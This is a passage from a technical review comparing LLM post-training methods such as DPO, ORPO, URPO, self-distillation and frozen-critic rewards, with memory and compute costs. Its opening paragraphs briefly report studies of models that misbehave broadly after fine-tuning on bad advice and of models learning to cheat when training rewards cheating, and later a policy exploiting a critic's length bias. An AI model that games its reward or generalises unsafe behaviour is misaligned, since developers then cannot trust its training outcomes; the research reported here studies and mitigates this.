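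Some of the variation may come only from the settings of each experiment. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a marked context, then fine-tuned it on bad advice inside that context. Outside that context, a 120-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 17% of cases on tests unrelated to the advice, compared with 41% for a similarly prompted model without the documents. The result did not hold reliably for models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked about as well on those tests, without any documents.

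All of the successful experiments combined documents with later training. Li and colleagues and Minder and colleagues followed the documents with SFT. The training they describe therefore uses the next-token loss throughout, but it still needs good example answers. Tice and colleagues added DPO, and Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. None of these studies compares documents alone with full RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training", and they do not expect documents to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

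## Can one network do every job?

PPO's three auxiliary networks are closely related to the policy. In InstructGPT, for example, all four networks began as versions of GPT-3. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make one pretrained network do several of these jobs. Most of the resulting methods need fewer networks than PPO but don't return to the next-token loss.

### DPO: the policy as its own reward model

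Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged two steps of RLHF, training the reward model and optimising the policy against it. They started from the exact solution to the penalised objective, which an earlier section derived:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

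r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is unknown, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores. When we subtract the score of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

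loss = −log σ( β log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

It is the same loss that trains a reward model, except that the network being adjusted is the policy.

Suppose the policy makes the preferred answer 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, a log ratio of +2, and the rejected answer 0.37 times as probable, a log ratio of −1. With β = 0.1, the implied scores are 0.2 and −0.1. The difference of 0.3 implies a 57% chance that a person prefers the first answer, so the loss is 0.55. Before training, both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the two log ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.85.

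Each pair influences training in proportion to the probability of the wrong order under the implied scores. That probability is 43% in the example and would be 57% with the ratios reversed. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization" also proved that, under mild assumptions, expressing the reward through the policy does not rule out any set of preferences. GenARM later made a very similar argument for its reward model.

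The proof doesn't cover what a policy will learn from a limited set of pairs. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so log ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss, 0.55, as +2 and −1. In the first case, the preferred answer is less probable than before training, and some of the lost probability may have gone to answers that nobody compared. SFT on the preferred answer would have raised its probability.

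DPO removes the reward model and the critic, but it still needs the reference model or its stored probabilities.

### ORPO: a preference term on top of SFT

One weakness of SFT is that training on preferred answers can also make rejected answers more probable. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's dataset of conversations and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. Both kinds of answer became more probable, and the rejected answers sometimes became more probable than the preferred ones. The two answers to a prompt share a topic and a style, so learning one also teaches the model much of the other, and the next-token loss has no term that specifically penalizes the rejected answer.

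ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a term that does this. Let P(y) be the typical probability of a token in answer y, calculated as the geometric mean over the answer, and let odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)). The loss is

next-token loss on y_w − λ log σ( log (odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)) )

Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.5 in the preferred answer and 0.4 in the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the preference term is 0.51 before weighting. The next-token loss is 0.69 per token. With a weight of λ = 0.1, the value for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the total loss is 0.74, and about 7% of it comes from the preference term.

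The next-token term also closes the loophole in DPO, because it rises if the preferred answer becomes less probable. This is probably why ORPO doesn't need a reference model. ORPO also needs no separate SFT stage, and it runs the network twice per pair, while standard DPO needs four runs, two of the policy and two of the reference model. Developers who store the reference probabilities for DPO can avoid some of these extra runs.

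Using odds instead of probabilities makes the penalty milder. If the typical token of the preferred answer has a probability of 0.8, reaching an odds ratio of 7.4 means lowering the rejected answer's probability to 0.35, while reaching a probability ratio of 7.4 would mean lowering it to 0.11. Hong and colleagues argue that suppressing rejected answers so heavily can damage a model that is still learning the task.

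They compared ORPO with DPO on OPT, a family of open models, and had a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model choose between the answers.

| Model size | ORPO's win rate against DPO, Anthropic conversations | ORPO's win rate against DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO's advantage grows with model size on both datasets, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting results at larger sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the best Mistral model trained with ORPO beat GPT-4's answers 12.2% of the time, against 11.0% for Zephyr β, a Mistral model trained with DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so this is close to a tie. When the researchers themselves trained Llama-2 7B with SFT and DPO, its answers were too poor to evaluate, even before the DPO stage, which suggests a problem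 with the baseline's settings.

DPO replaces the pretraining objective with a pairwise loss, while ORPO adds a pairwise loss to it. Both need pairs of answers that somebody has already compared.

### Reward models that write their judgements

A generative reward model keeps the language model's original last layer and judges by predicting words instead of outputting a single number. Its prompt contains a question, one or more answers and scoring instructions, and it writes the scores as text, often after some reasoning. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that this kind of model can score one answer, compare two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer.

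Since this kind of judge has the same architecture as the policy, one network can do both jobs and switch between them according to the prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, trained a model this way, using GRPO on a mixture of three tasks:

- For mathematics and programming problems, the model writes answers and a program checks them.
- For questions with answers that people or other models have already ranked, the model writes a score for each answer. Its reward is the agreement between its ranking and the existing one.
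- For open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers, then reads all eight in a single prompt and scores them. Those scores become the answers' rewards.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the existing ranking is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. The model has two pairs right and one wrong, so its reward is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

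Lu and colleagues add open-ended requests to the mixture only after 100 steps, so that the model learns to judge before training relies on its judgements. GRPO has no critic, and they set the KL penalty to zero, which makes the reference model unnecessary. The policy is therefore the only network in memory.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o judged the instruction-following test, and the mathematics score is an average over six benchmarks.

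| Training | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 |
| GRPO with a separate standard reward model | 36.4 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with a separate generative reward model | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| URPO | 44.8 | 35.7 |

The gain in instruction following held up on other models. URPO beat the separate generative reward model by 2.5 points on Qwen3-8B and by 5.3 on a version of Llama 3.1 8B. In mathematics, the gain did not hold up, as URPO was 0.2 points behind on Qwen3-8B and one point ahead on Llama. At this size, giving one network both jobs does not seem to have hurt performance and may have improved it.

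The paper also reports that URPO produces a better judge than the reward model it replaces. URPO scored 85.2% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer, while the reward model scored 83.6%. But the 85.2% comes from a version that never trained on open-ended requests, and that version scored only 31.4 on instruction following.

A version trained without any ranked answers scored only 62.4% on RewardBench, compared with 57.2% for the untrained model. Merging the two networks removes the reward model, but training still requires the ranked answers that would have trained it.

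*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) also uses one network as writer and evaluator, here for research reports. The evaluator chooses the scoring criteria and earns a reward when the reports written under them are consistent. Consistency is easy to measure without human judges, but criteria that encourage the same mistake in every report would also produce it.

According to the technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, a large commercial-scale model, also judges its own outputs, acting as a generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. Its training still involved many other networks. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes how developers trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged more than ten of them into one by distillation. During distillation, the final model writes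 text, and training moves its probability for every possible next token towards the specialists' probabilities. The training system keeps the specialists' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed.

### Self-distillation: the same model with more information

Distillation normally requires a stronger model as the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues' method, which an earlier section introduced, uses the policy itself. The teacher is the policy with feedback f in its prompt, and the student is the policy without it. The loss compares their predictions at every token of the answer that the student wrote:

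Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The update changes only the student's side, since otherwise the teacher could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code whose range ends at n + 1. The feedback is "Don't include n." The model then rereads its code with this feedback in the prompt, without writing a new answer. Suppose the probability of the "+" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 (made-up numbers). The logarithm of the ratio, −2.2, is that token's advantage, while tokens unrelated to the mistake get advantages near zero. GRPO would have penalised every token equally. The self-teacher provides the token-by-token detail that PPO needs a critic for.

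In the programming comparison reported earlier, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers. When the environment reports only success or failure, the teacher can instead receive one of the model's own correct answers to the same question. On science questions and tool use, this averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO scored about three points higher in biology on both models tested.

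Hübotter and colleagues also tried a version that uses the next-token loss. The teacher wrote new answers after seeing the feedback, and the student trained on the successful ones with SFT. This reached 42.7%, slightly better than GRPO but well below self-distillation's 48.8%, and it required twice as many generated answers. Self-distillation probably did better because it corrects the student's own mistakes where they occur, instead of training the student to copy the teacher's finished answers.

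The method uses no external teacher or reward model, but its stable versions use more than one set of weights:

| Teacher's weights | Best accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|
| The current policy's | 36.1% |
| The starting policy's, frozen | 48.8% |
| A slow-moving average of the policy's | 49.3% |
| A mixture of the current and starting teachers | 50.6% |

With only a single set of weights, training eventually diverged and the model did worse than with GRPO. The other three versions need a second copy of the weights, as methods with a reference model do. The two evolving teachers did slightly better than the frozen one, so the teacher seems to benefit from what the student learns, provided the teacher changes slowly. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, groups the method with OPSD, which shows the teacher a reference solution and keeps the teacher's weights frozen.

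The teacher's extra information makes a large difference. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a separate frozen model wrote critiques for the teacher that followed the student's solution step by step. This required another network, but it scored 16.1 points higher than GRPO and 5.3 points higher than showing the teacher a reference solution. A reference solution usually solves the problem differently from the student, so a teacher that has read it pushes the student to change correct steps as well as wrong ones.

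A self-teacher can also stop being useful as the model improves. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that self-distillation helps most when every attempt at a problem fails, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Once the model starts to succeed, the teacher's biases can interfere with learning from the reward. A method that switches from the teacher to the reward averaged 70.3% on science questions with Qwen3-8B, 4.6 points above self-distillation alone and 13.6 above GRPO. These margins may be inflated, because Hübotter and colleagues' GRPO runs averaged 71% with the same model on the same four subjects from the same benchmark, though the training settings may have differed.

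### A critic that also supplies the reward

Another way to use one fewer network is to keep the critic and remove the source of the reward. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. After each token, a well-trained critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer will be correct, so its prediction after the last token is a judgement of the finished answer.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, use that last prediction as the reward. They first train a critic with ordinary PPO and then freeze it. The frozen critic then sets the reward for each new answer, so no program has to check the answers during this stage. They call the method reward-free policy optimisation, although it still uses a reward. The advantage of a token is the reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. One pass of the critic over the answer provides all these numbers.

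The critic's raw predictions made a poor reward because, among equally correct answers to the same problem, longer ones got lower scores. Training a policy on the raw score made its answers 73% shorter within 100 steps and lowered its accuracy on held-out problems by 17 points. The researchers therefore subtracted a correction for length, then gave a reward of 1 to answers above a threshold and 0 to the rest. They fitted the correction and the threshold on 512 answers that a program had checked, and the resulting rewards matched the program's verdicts on 93% of them.

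The threshold removes the incentive to keep raising the score. One run with the length correction but no threshold reached 29.2% on the AIME 2026 mathematics exam, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with checked answers, but then fell to 16.2%. Three runs with both the correction and the threshold remained stable for more than 300 steps.

Freezing the critic removes its update, which had taken 151 seconds per training step:

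| | PPO with checked answers | Frozen critic as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step | 582 seconds | 421 seconds |
| Peak memory per graphics processor | 32.4 GB | 23.0 GB |
| GPU-hours for 300 steps | 388 | 281 |
| Average accuracy on four tests | 41.8% | 41.1% |

Training the critic had first taken 901 GPU-hours, more than eight times the 107 that a 300-step run saves. The same training also produced the starting policy, and the PPO baseline began from the same policy and critic, so not all of those hours should count against the critic. Even so, the method looks worthwhile only for a developer who already has a good critic or plans to reuse one. By the same timings, a method like GRPO that never runs a critic would save another 37 seconds per step. The frozen critic's advantage over GRPO is that it allows training on problems without known answers.

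The near-tie in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because there was little gain to match. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, and 300 more steps of PPO added only 1.8 points with every answer checked and 1.1 with the frozen critic. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning had come earlier, in the 901-hour run, which used about 563,000 checked answers and raised the average from 35.5% to 40.0%. The experiment shows that training can continue with a frozen critic without ruining the policy, but not that the critic can replace checked answers from the start. The reward also became more lenient as the policy changed, and by step 300 it accepted about five percentage points more answers than were correct.

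Unlike a program that checks final answers, a critic can score an unfinished answer. When Li and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, about half were unfinished. The policy trained with the frozen critic averaged 47.6% accuracy on held-out problems, compared with 46.6% for PPO with the same limit, and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers finished, the critic's scores became unreliable, and training lowered accuracy by ten points.

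The paper also questions one reason for dropping critics, that they make training unstable on long answers. Training failed in 23 of the 29 runs that updated the policy several times per batch of answers, compared with 8 of the 45 runs that updated it once. The runs also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. All the experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems.

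### One frozen model with small corrections

The methods so far remove some of the networks in RLHF. LoRA makes it possible to keep all four roles while storing one large model. Switching off a LoRA correction turns the trained model back into the original. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, used this to fit PPO into less memory. Their Hydra-RLHF has one frozen base model, two LoRA corrections and two output layers:

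| Role | LoRA correction | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The policy's | Next-token probabilities |
| Reference model | None | Next-token probabilities |
| Reward model | None | Score |
| Critic | The critic's | Score |

The base model has to be both a good starting policy and a good reward model before PPO begins. The researchers therefore train it on pairs of answers, using the next-token loss on the preferred answer plus 0.1 times the usual reward-model loss. This combined loss resembles ORPO's, but the reward-model term trains a separate output layer to score answers and doesn't directly lower the rejected answer's next-token probabilities.

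For Llama 7B, ordinary PPO with LoRA kept 53 GB of model weights in memory, and Hydra-RLHF kept 16 GB. The shared model still has to run once for each role, but the freed memory let an 80 GB GPU process four examples at a time instead of one, which cut the time per example from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

GPT-4 compared the answers from each method with those from all the others. The table gives win rates averaged over four datasets for Llama and two for the smaller OPT model.

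| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| PPO with LoRA, separate models | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Hydra-RLHF | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Hydra-RLHF with one correction for policy and critic | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Using one network to both predict and judge text helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that a 1.3-billion-parameter model may lack the capacity to do both at once. Self-distillation likewise produced the largest gains on the larger models.

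The last row shows that both models did worse than with SFT alone when the policy and the critic used the same correction. URPO later shared every weight between answering and judging, apparently without such harm. The results aren't directly comparable, but one plausible reason for the difference is that URPO's judge writes its scores as text, using the model's existing output layer, whereas PPO's critic has to predict a number after every token while the policy keeps changing.

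The same switch should work outside PPO. A developer who trains with DPO and LoRA can get the reference probabilities by turning the correction off, and self-distillation could get its frozen teacher the same way. The slow-moving teacher would need only a second small correction. In each case the number of jobs stays the same, but only one copy of the large weights is in memory.

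## What does each approach cost?

An extra network takes up memory for as long as training needs it, and a network being trained takes up far more than a frozen one. Memory is the easiest requirement to calculate in advance. Generating and judging answers often takes more resources, and every online method must do both, whether or not it adds a network.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

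*BAdam* (2024), a paper about training with less memory, estimates that Adam, the usual optimiser, needs about 18 bytes of memory for each parameter it trains. Two bytes hold the 16-bit weight used in the network's computations, and four hold a more precise copy. Another four hold the gradient, and eight hold two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. A frozen network needs only the 16-bit weights, or 2 bytes per parameter. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 126 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

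The table applies these figures to a 7-billion-parameter policy with auxiliary networks of the same size. The last column counts the arithmetic operations in one training pass over an answer, excluding generation. It assumes a network performs about 2 operations per parameter to read a token and 6 to train on it, an estimate from Li and colleagues' work on turning a frozen critic into a source of reward.

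| Method | Networks that learn | Frozen networks | Memory | Operations per parameter, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, hindsight relabelling, control tokens, document training | Policy | None | 126 GB | 6 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 140 GB | 8 |
| GRPO with an answer-checking program | Policy | Reference model | 140 GB | 10 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 154 GB | 12 |
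| PPO with four networks | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 280 GB | 20 |

(GRPO and PPO read each answer one extra time to record the policy's probabilities before the update, which clipping needs.)

PPO needs 154 GB more than SFT, and the critic accounts for 126 GB of that. Removing the reward model saves only 14 GB. Some next-token methods also need more memory in practice than their position in the table suggests. ALT, which labels answers in ordinary words, used a reference model in its toxicity experiments, so it would need 140 GB.

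The total of 18 bytes per parameter depends on how gradients are stored. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way to split this memory across processors, stores them in 16 bits and counts 16 bytes per parameter. That would lower the SFT figure to 112 GB.

The number of networks is a misleading measure of memory use when the networks differ in size. GRPO would need 142 GB with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and 280 GB with a 70-billion-parameter one. PPO with four small networks would also need 280 GB. By the same calculation, InstructGPT's auxiliary networks would take up 84% of the memory when training the 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 13% when training the 175-billion-parameter one, because the reward model and critic stayed the same size.

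Memory use can depend more on which weights a developer trains than on the number of networks. If a developer uses LoRA and trains 0.4% as many parameters as the full model has, SFT needs about 14.5 GB. PPO with four separate networks then needs about 57 GB, less than half of what full SFT needs. Santacroce and colleagues used LoRA in all their PPO experiments and left out full fine-tuning because of its "extreme cost". BAdam trains every weight, but only one block of the network at a time. With 32 blocks, it would need 17.5 GB for SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model.

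### Memory that grows with the text

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network keeps while it computes gradients. The memory they need grows with the length of the text, the number of texts in memory at once, and the width and depth of the network, according to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. A developer can discard some activations and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes time.

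Every network that learns needs memory for its own activations. When Li and colleagues froze the critic of a 4-billion-parameter model, they measured a saving of 9.4 GB on each of eight GPUs. This was more than the 7.0 GB expected from the byte count, and they attribute the difference to activations.

With long texts, activations can take up more memory than everything else. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates that GRPO on Qwen3.5-4B needs at least 3 GiB for every thousand tokens, on top of the weights and optimiser. Evolution strategies, by contrast, test random changes to the weights and never compute a gradient. The paper estimates that full GRPO needs about 35 times as much memory as evolution strategies, and that GRPO with LoRA still needs more than 30 times as much. LoRA shrinks the gradients and the optimiser's data but does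 little to reduce activations.

Generating answers also takes memory. As a model writes an answer, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, these take about half a megabyte per token, so writing 64 answers of 1,000 tokens at once needs about 34 GB. Qwen3.5-4B stores one-sixteenth as much per token and would need about 2 GB. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that writing fewer answers at a time lowers peak memory use proportionally but is slower. Hindsight relabelling and the feedback-conditional policy need this memory as much as GRPO does, because all three sample answers during training.

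### Writing and judging the answers

The online stage of the feedback-conditional policy uses a simple loss, but it can require many generated answers and comments. In each sampling step of the best mathematics run, Luo and colleagues had the policy write four answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and GPT-5-nano commented on all 8,192. Those answers were enough for four updates to the model. Accuracy peaked within 30 steps, by which point GPT-5-nano had written up to 246,000 comments, close to the number of answers that InstructGPT's reward model scored (about 256,000).

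Using the next-token loss didn't reduce the cost of judging here, since the GRPO baseline got its scores from the same judge, GPT-5-nano. The judge's prompt also included the correct final answer to each problem, which probably explains why such a small model was good enough. Even the online stage therefore relied on problems with known answers.

Training an extra network can be a cheaper way to get many judgements. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) deals with agents that follow written instructions over many steps. Asking a large language model about every step during training would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers collected its feedback in batches, trained a small feedback model on it, and had the policy imitate the actions this model approved. A reward model saves human work in the same way. Without one, a developer must go back to the original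 judge for every new answer, unless a program can check it.

AI judges reduce the cost of human labels but don't simplify the rest of training. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that reinforcement learning from AI feedback still has all the computational complexity of the standard pipeline with a policy and a critic.

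### Labels, documents and longer texts

Offline methods collect judgements once, while online methods need new ones in every run. But a pretraining corpus contains far more text than a few hundred thousand answers, so the size of the classifier matters more there.

Writing documents about good behaviour can take more computation than training a model on them. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore performs about 140 billion operations to write each token, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 42 billion. Discarded drafts add only to the computation used for writing. The developer also has to write the specification and check that the documents follow it, which takes human time.

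Adding feedback to the text makes it longer, though often not by much. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, the comment in the prompt was one sentence and answers averaged about 600 tokens. Chain of Hindsight adds much more, because it puts two whole answers into each text. It also mixes in four pretraining examples for every feedback example, and these would take up about four-fifths of the training computation if all the examples were of similar length.

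A method that adds no parameters can still use more computation than one that adds three networks if it makes more training passes. Zhang and colleagues' Hindsight Instruction Relabeling trains for ten passes on each batch of answers. That takes 60 operations per parameter for each token, three times the figure for one pass of PPO with four networks, not counting the extra combinations that the contrastive term evaluates. PPO can also make several passes, which would raise its figure.

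### Parts that have to run together

*ReaL* (2024), which presents a system for running RLHF efficiently, breaks one round of PPO into six jobs for four networks:

1. The policy writes answers.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The critic predicts the reward.
4. The reference model computes its probabilities.
5. The policy trains.
6. The critic trains.

Jobs 2 to 4 can run at the same time, but they can't start until job 1 finishes, and the last two jobs can't start until all three are done. The jobs also use the hardware differently, because a network can process a finished answer in one pass but has to generate an answer one token at a time. An arrangement that suits training may therefore leave processors idle during generation. ReaL deals with this by moving parameters between processors from one job to the next.

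SFT involves only one of these jobs. DPO involves two, and the developer can finish running the reference model before training starts. Hindsight relabelling needs generation, training and a program that checks answers. GRPO adds the reference model to these, and sometimes a reward model.

Moving to online training adds the most complexity, even without an auxiliary network. An online method needs software that generates text quickly, a way to copy new weights into it after each update, and a judge that stays available throughout training. If the judge is a commercial model, an outage can stop the run, and an update to the judge can change what it rewards. When the policy works as an agent, the developer also has to run the computers it acts on.

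Next-token methods also need tuning. Zhang and colleagues list 16 settings for their PPO baseline and 11 for hindsight relabelling, including the weights of its two added loss terms. Their search for good PPO settings took 16 runs, more than the 12 needed for the results. For the feedback-conditional policy, Luo and colleagues found that halving the batch size raised average accuracy by 2.4 points, and averaging the loss over whole answers instead of tokens raised it by 0.7. A developer who moves from PPO to a next-token method therefore saves some tuning, but probably less than the simpler loss suggests.

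### When does a critic repay its cost?

GRPO doesn't need the critic's 126 GB of memory, but it has to sample several answers to each prompt to estimate the expected reward, so the better choice depends partly on how much compute it takes to generate them. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same loss but calculated advantages differently.

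The researchers varied the batch size (the number of answers used for each update) and how much PPO relied on the critic's predictions instead of the final reward. The final reward's direct weight in the advantage of a long answer's first token was almost zero when PPO relied heavily on the critic, and about 14% when it relied on it lightly.

In the mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-3B answered each problem in a single response. In the terminal experiment, Qwen3.5-4B completed tasks on a computer by typing commands, with up to 64 turns per attempt. The table gives average test scores.

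| Task | Answers or attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, light reliance on critic | PPO, heavy reliance on critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 47.3% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 46.9% |
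| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | Not tested |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | Not tested |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | Not tested |

PPO scored higher than GRPO when batches were small. GRPO matched the light version of PPO at batches of 1,024 answers in mathematics and 2,048 attempts on terminal tasks, and it beat the heavy version in mathematics. The mathematics scores are averages over three training runs, but each terminal score comes from a single run, so the gaps on terminal tasks are less certain.

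On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 spent training the critic beforehand, which Wei and colleagues did once for all their terminal runs. A single run would therefore take about 141 GPU-hours including critic training, less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 attempts per update, the critic no longer improved the result, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation than PPO.

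The critic could save so much because generation made up about 80% of GRPO's estimated cost on these tasks. The estimates leave out the cost of the ordinary processors that ran the agents' commands. That cost grows with the number of attempts, so including it would increase the critic's advantage at small batch sizes.

### Why larger batches favour GRPO

Each update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction that would raise the average reward fastest. Sampling makes this estimate noisy because a few answers may receive unusually high or low rewards. A larger batch averages out the noise. A critic also reduces noise, but errors in its predictions can bias the estimate in a consistently wrong direction, and a larger batch doesn't remove this bias.

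Wei and colleagues measure the quality of an estimate by the cosine of its angle to the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They approximate the expected value as

cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν / B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000 (made-up numbers):

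| Batch size | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

PPO's estimate is better up to a batch size of about 4,300, and GRPO's is better above that. If PPO relied less on its critic, c would be closer to 1, and GRPO's estimate would become better only at a larger batch size, or never. This fits the mathematics results, where GRPO overtook only the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic.

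Noise also tends to grow with the number of actions in a task, since a single reward at the end provides less information about each action when there are more of them. In a simulation of a running robot, GRPO's ν rose from 144 with five actions to 4,032 with 200. In a pendulum-balancing task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook PPO with heavy reliance rose from 4 for five actions to 256 for 25 and 65,536 for 200.

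The researchers measured these gradients only in the two simulations, so the explanation is less certain for language models. The critic networks also received information hidden from the policy, such as a worked solution in mathematics or the grading tests on terminal tasks. Removing this information made little difference in mathematics, but the researchers didn't report the same check for terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest.

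A critic is thus most worthwhile for developers with small compute budgets, who may also have the most trouble fitting one in memory. Using LoRA or sharing weights between the policy and the critic would reduce the memory needed. "Small" is relative here too, as every terminal run used at least eight H100s, which are data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

Online next-token methods usually have no critic, so they probably need large batches too. Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy used about 2,048 answers per update in its best mathematics run. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a critic no longer helped at 1,024 answers per update, so the feedback-conditional policy probably lost little by not having one. Omitting the critic would be harder to justify for an agent that takes hours over each attempt, because collecting thousands of attempts for every update could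 require far more resources than training a critic.

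## Which approach performs better under equal conditions?

Most published comparisons of next-token methods with reinforcement learning change several things at once. The critic experiments in the previous section were better controlled. Wei and colleagues started PPO and GRPO from the same policy and matched the number of answers per update.

### What has to match

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same model, learn from the same feedback, and get equal compute and tuning. Either both train online or both train offline. The final evaluation uses an evaluator that neither method trained against.

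Compute is hard to equalise because methods use it for different things. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives three online preference methods the same 20,000 prompts per iteration. For each prompt, one method generates 16 answers and needs 16 evaluations by a judge. Another generates 8 answers but needs 20 evaluations. The third generates 8 answers and needs 16 evaluations, but trains the policy in two stages instead of one. Which method uses the least compute depends on how much each answer, evaluation and training stage requires.

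Matching methods on one quantity can also put one of them at a disadvantage. *Humanline* (2025) limits GRPO to two answers per prompt so that it trains on about as much data as online DPO. With two answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so GRPO cannot use the size of the difference between the answers' scores.

The table applies these criteria to the next-token methods from earlier sections. "Reward prompt" is the control-token method that writes a numerical score before the answer. (The control-token experiment in pretraining had no RLHF baseline.)

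| | HIR and PPO | Chain of Hindsight and PPO | Reward prompt and PPO | Feedback-conditional policy and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same feedback | Yes | Human comparisons for both | Same kind of reward score | Same judge, but comments for one and scores for the other |
| Online or offline | Both online | Offline and online | Offline and online | Both online, after an offline stage for one |
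| Equal compute | Not shown | Not shown | No, 65 and 730 GPU-hours | Not shown |
| Equal tuning | Doubtful, PPO tuned on one task of 12 | Doubtful, PPO barely beat SFT | No, PPO system not fully optimised | Doubtful, only one of seven versions matched GRPO |
| Independent evaluator | Known answers | Human raters | GPT-4 and human raters | Known answers |

The comparison in the last column is the closest to a fair test, and it was a tie. HIR's 33-point lead over PPO is due more to the weakness of that PPO baseline than to relabelling.

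### DPO and PPO in 2024

Researchers have compared DPO with PPO much more carefully. DPO removes the separate reward model, so these studies help show what that model contributes, although DPO isn't a next-token method.

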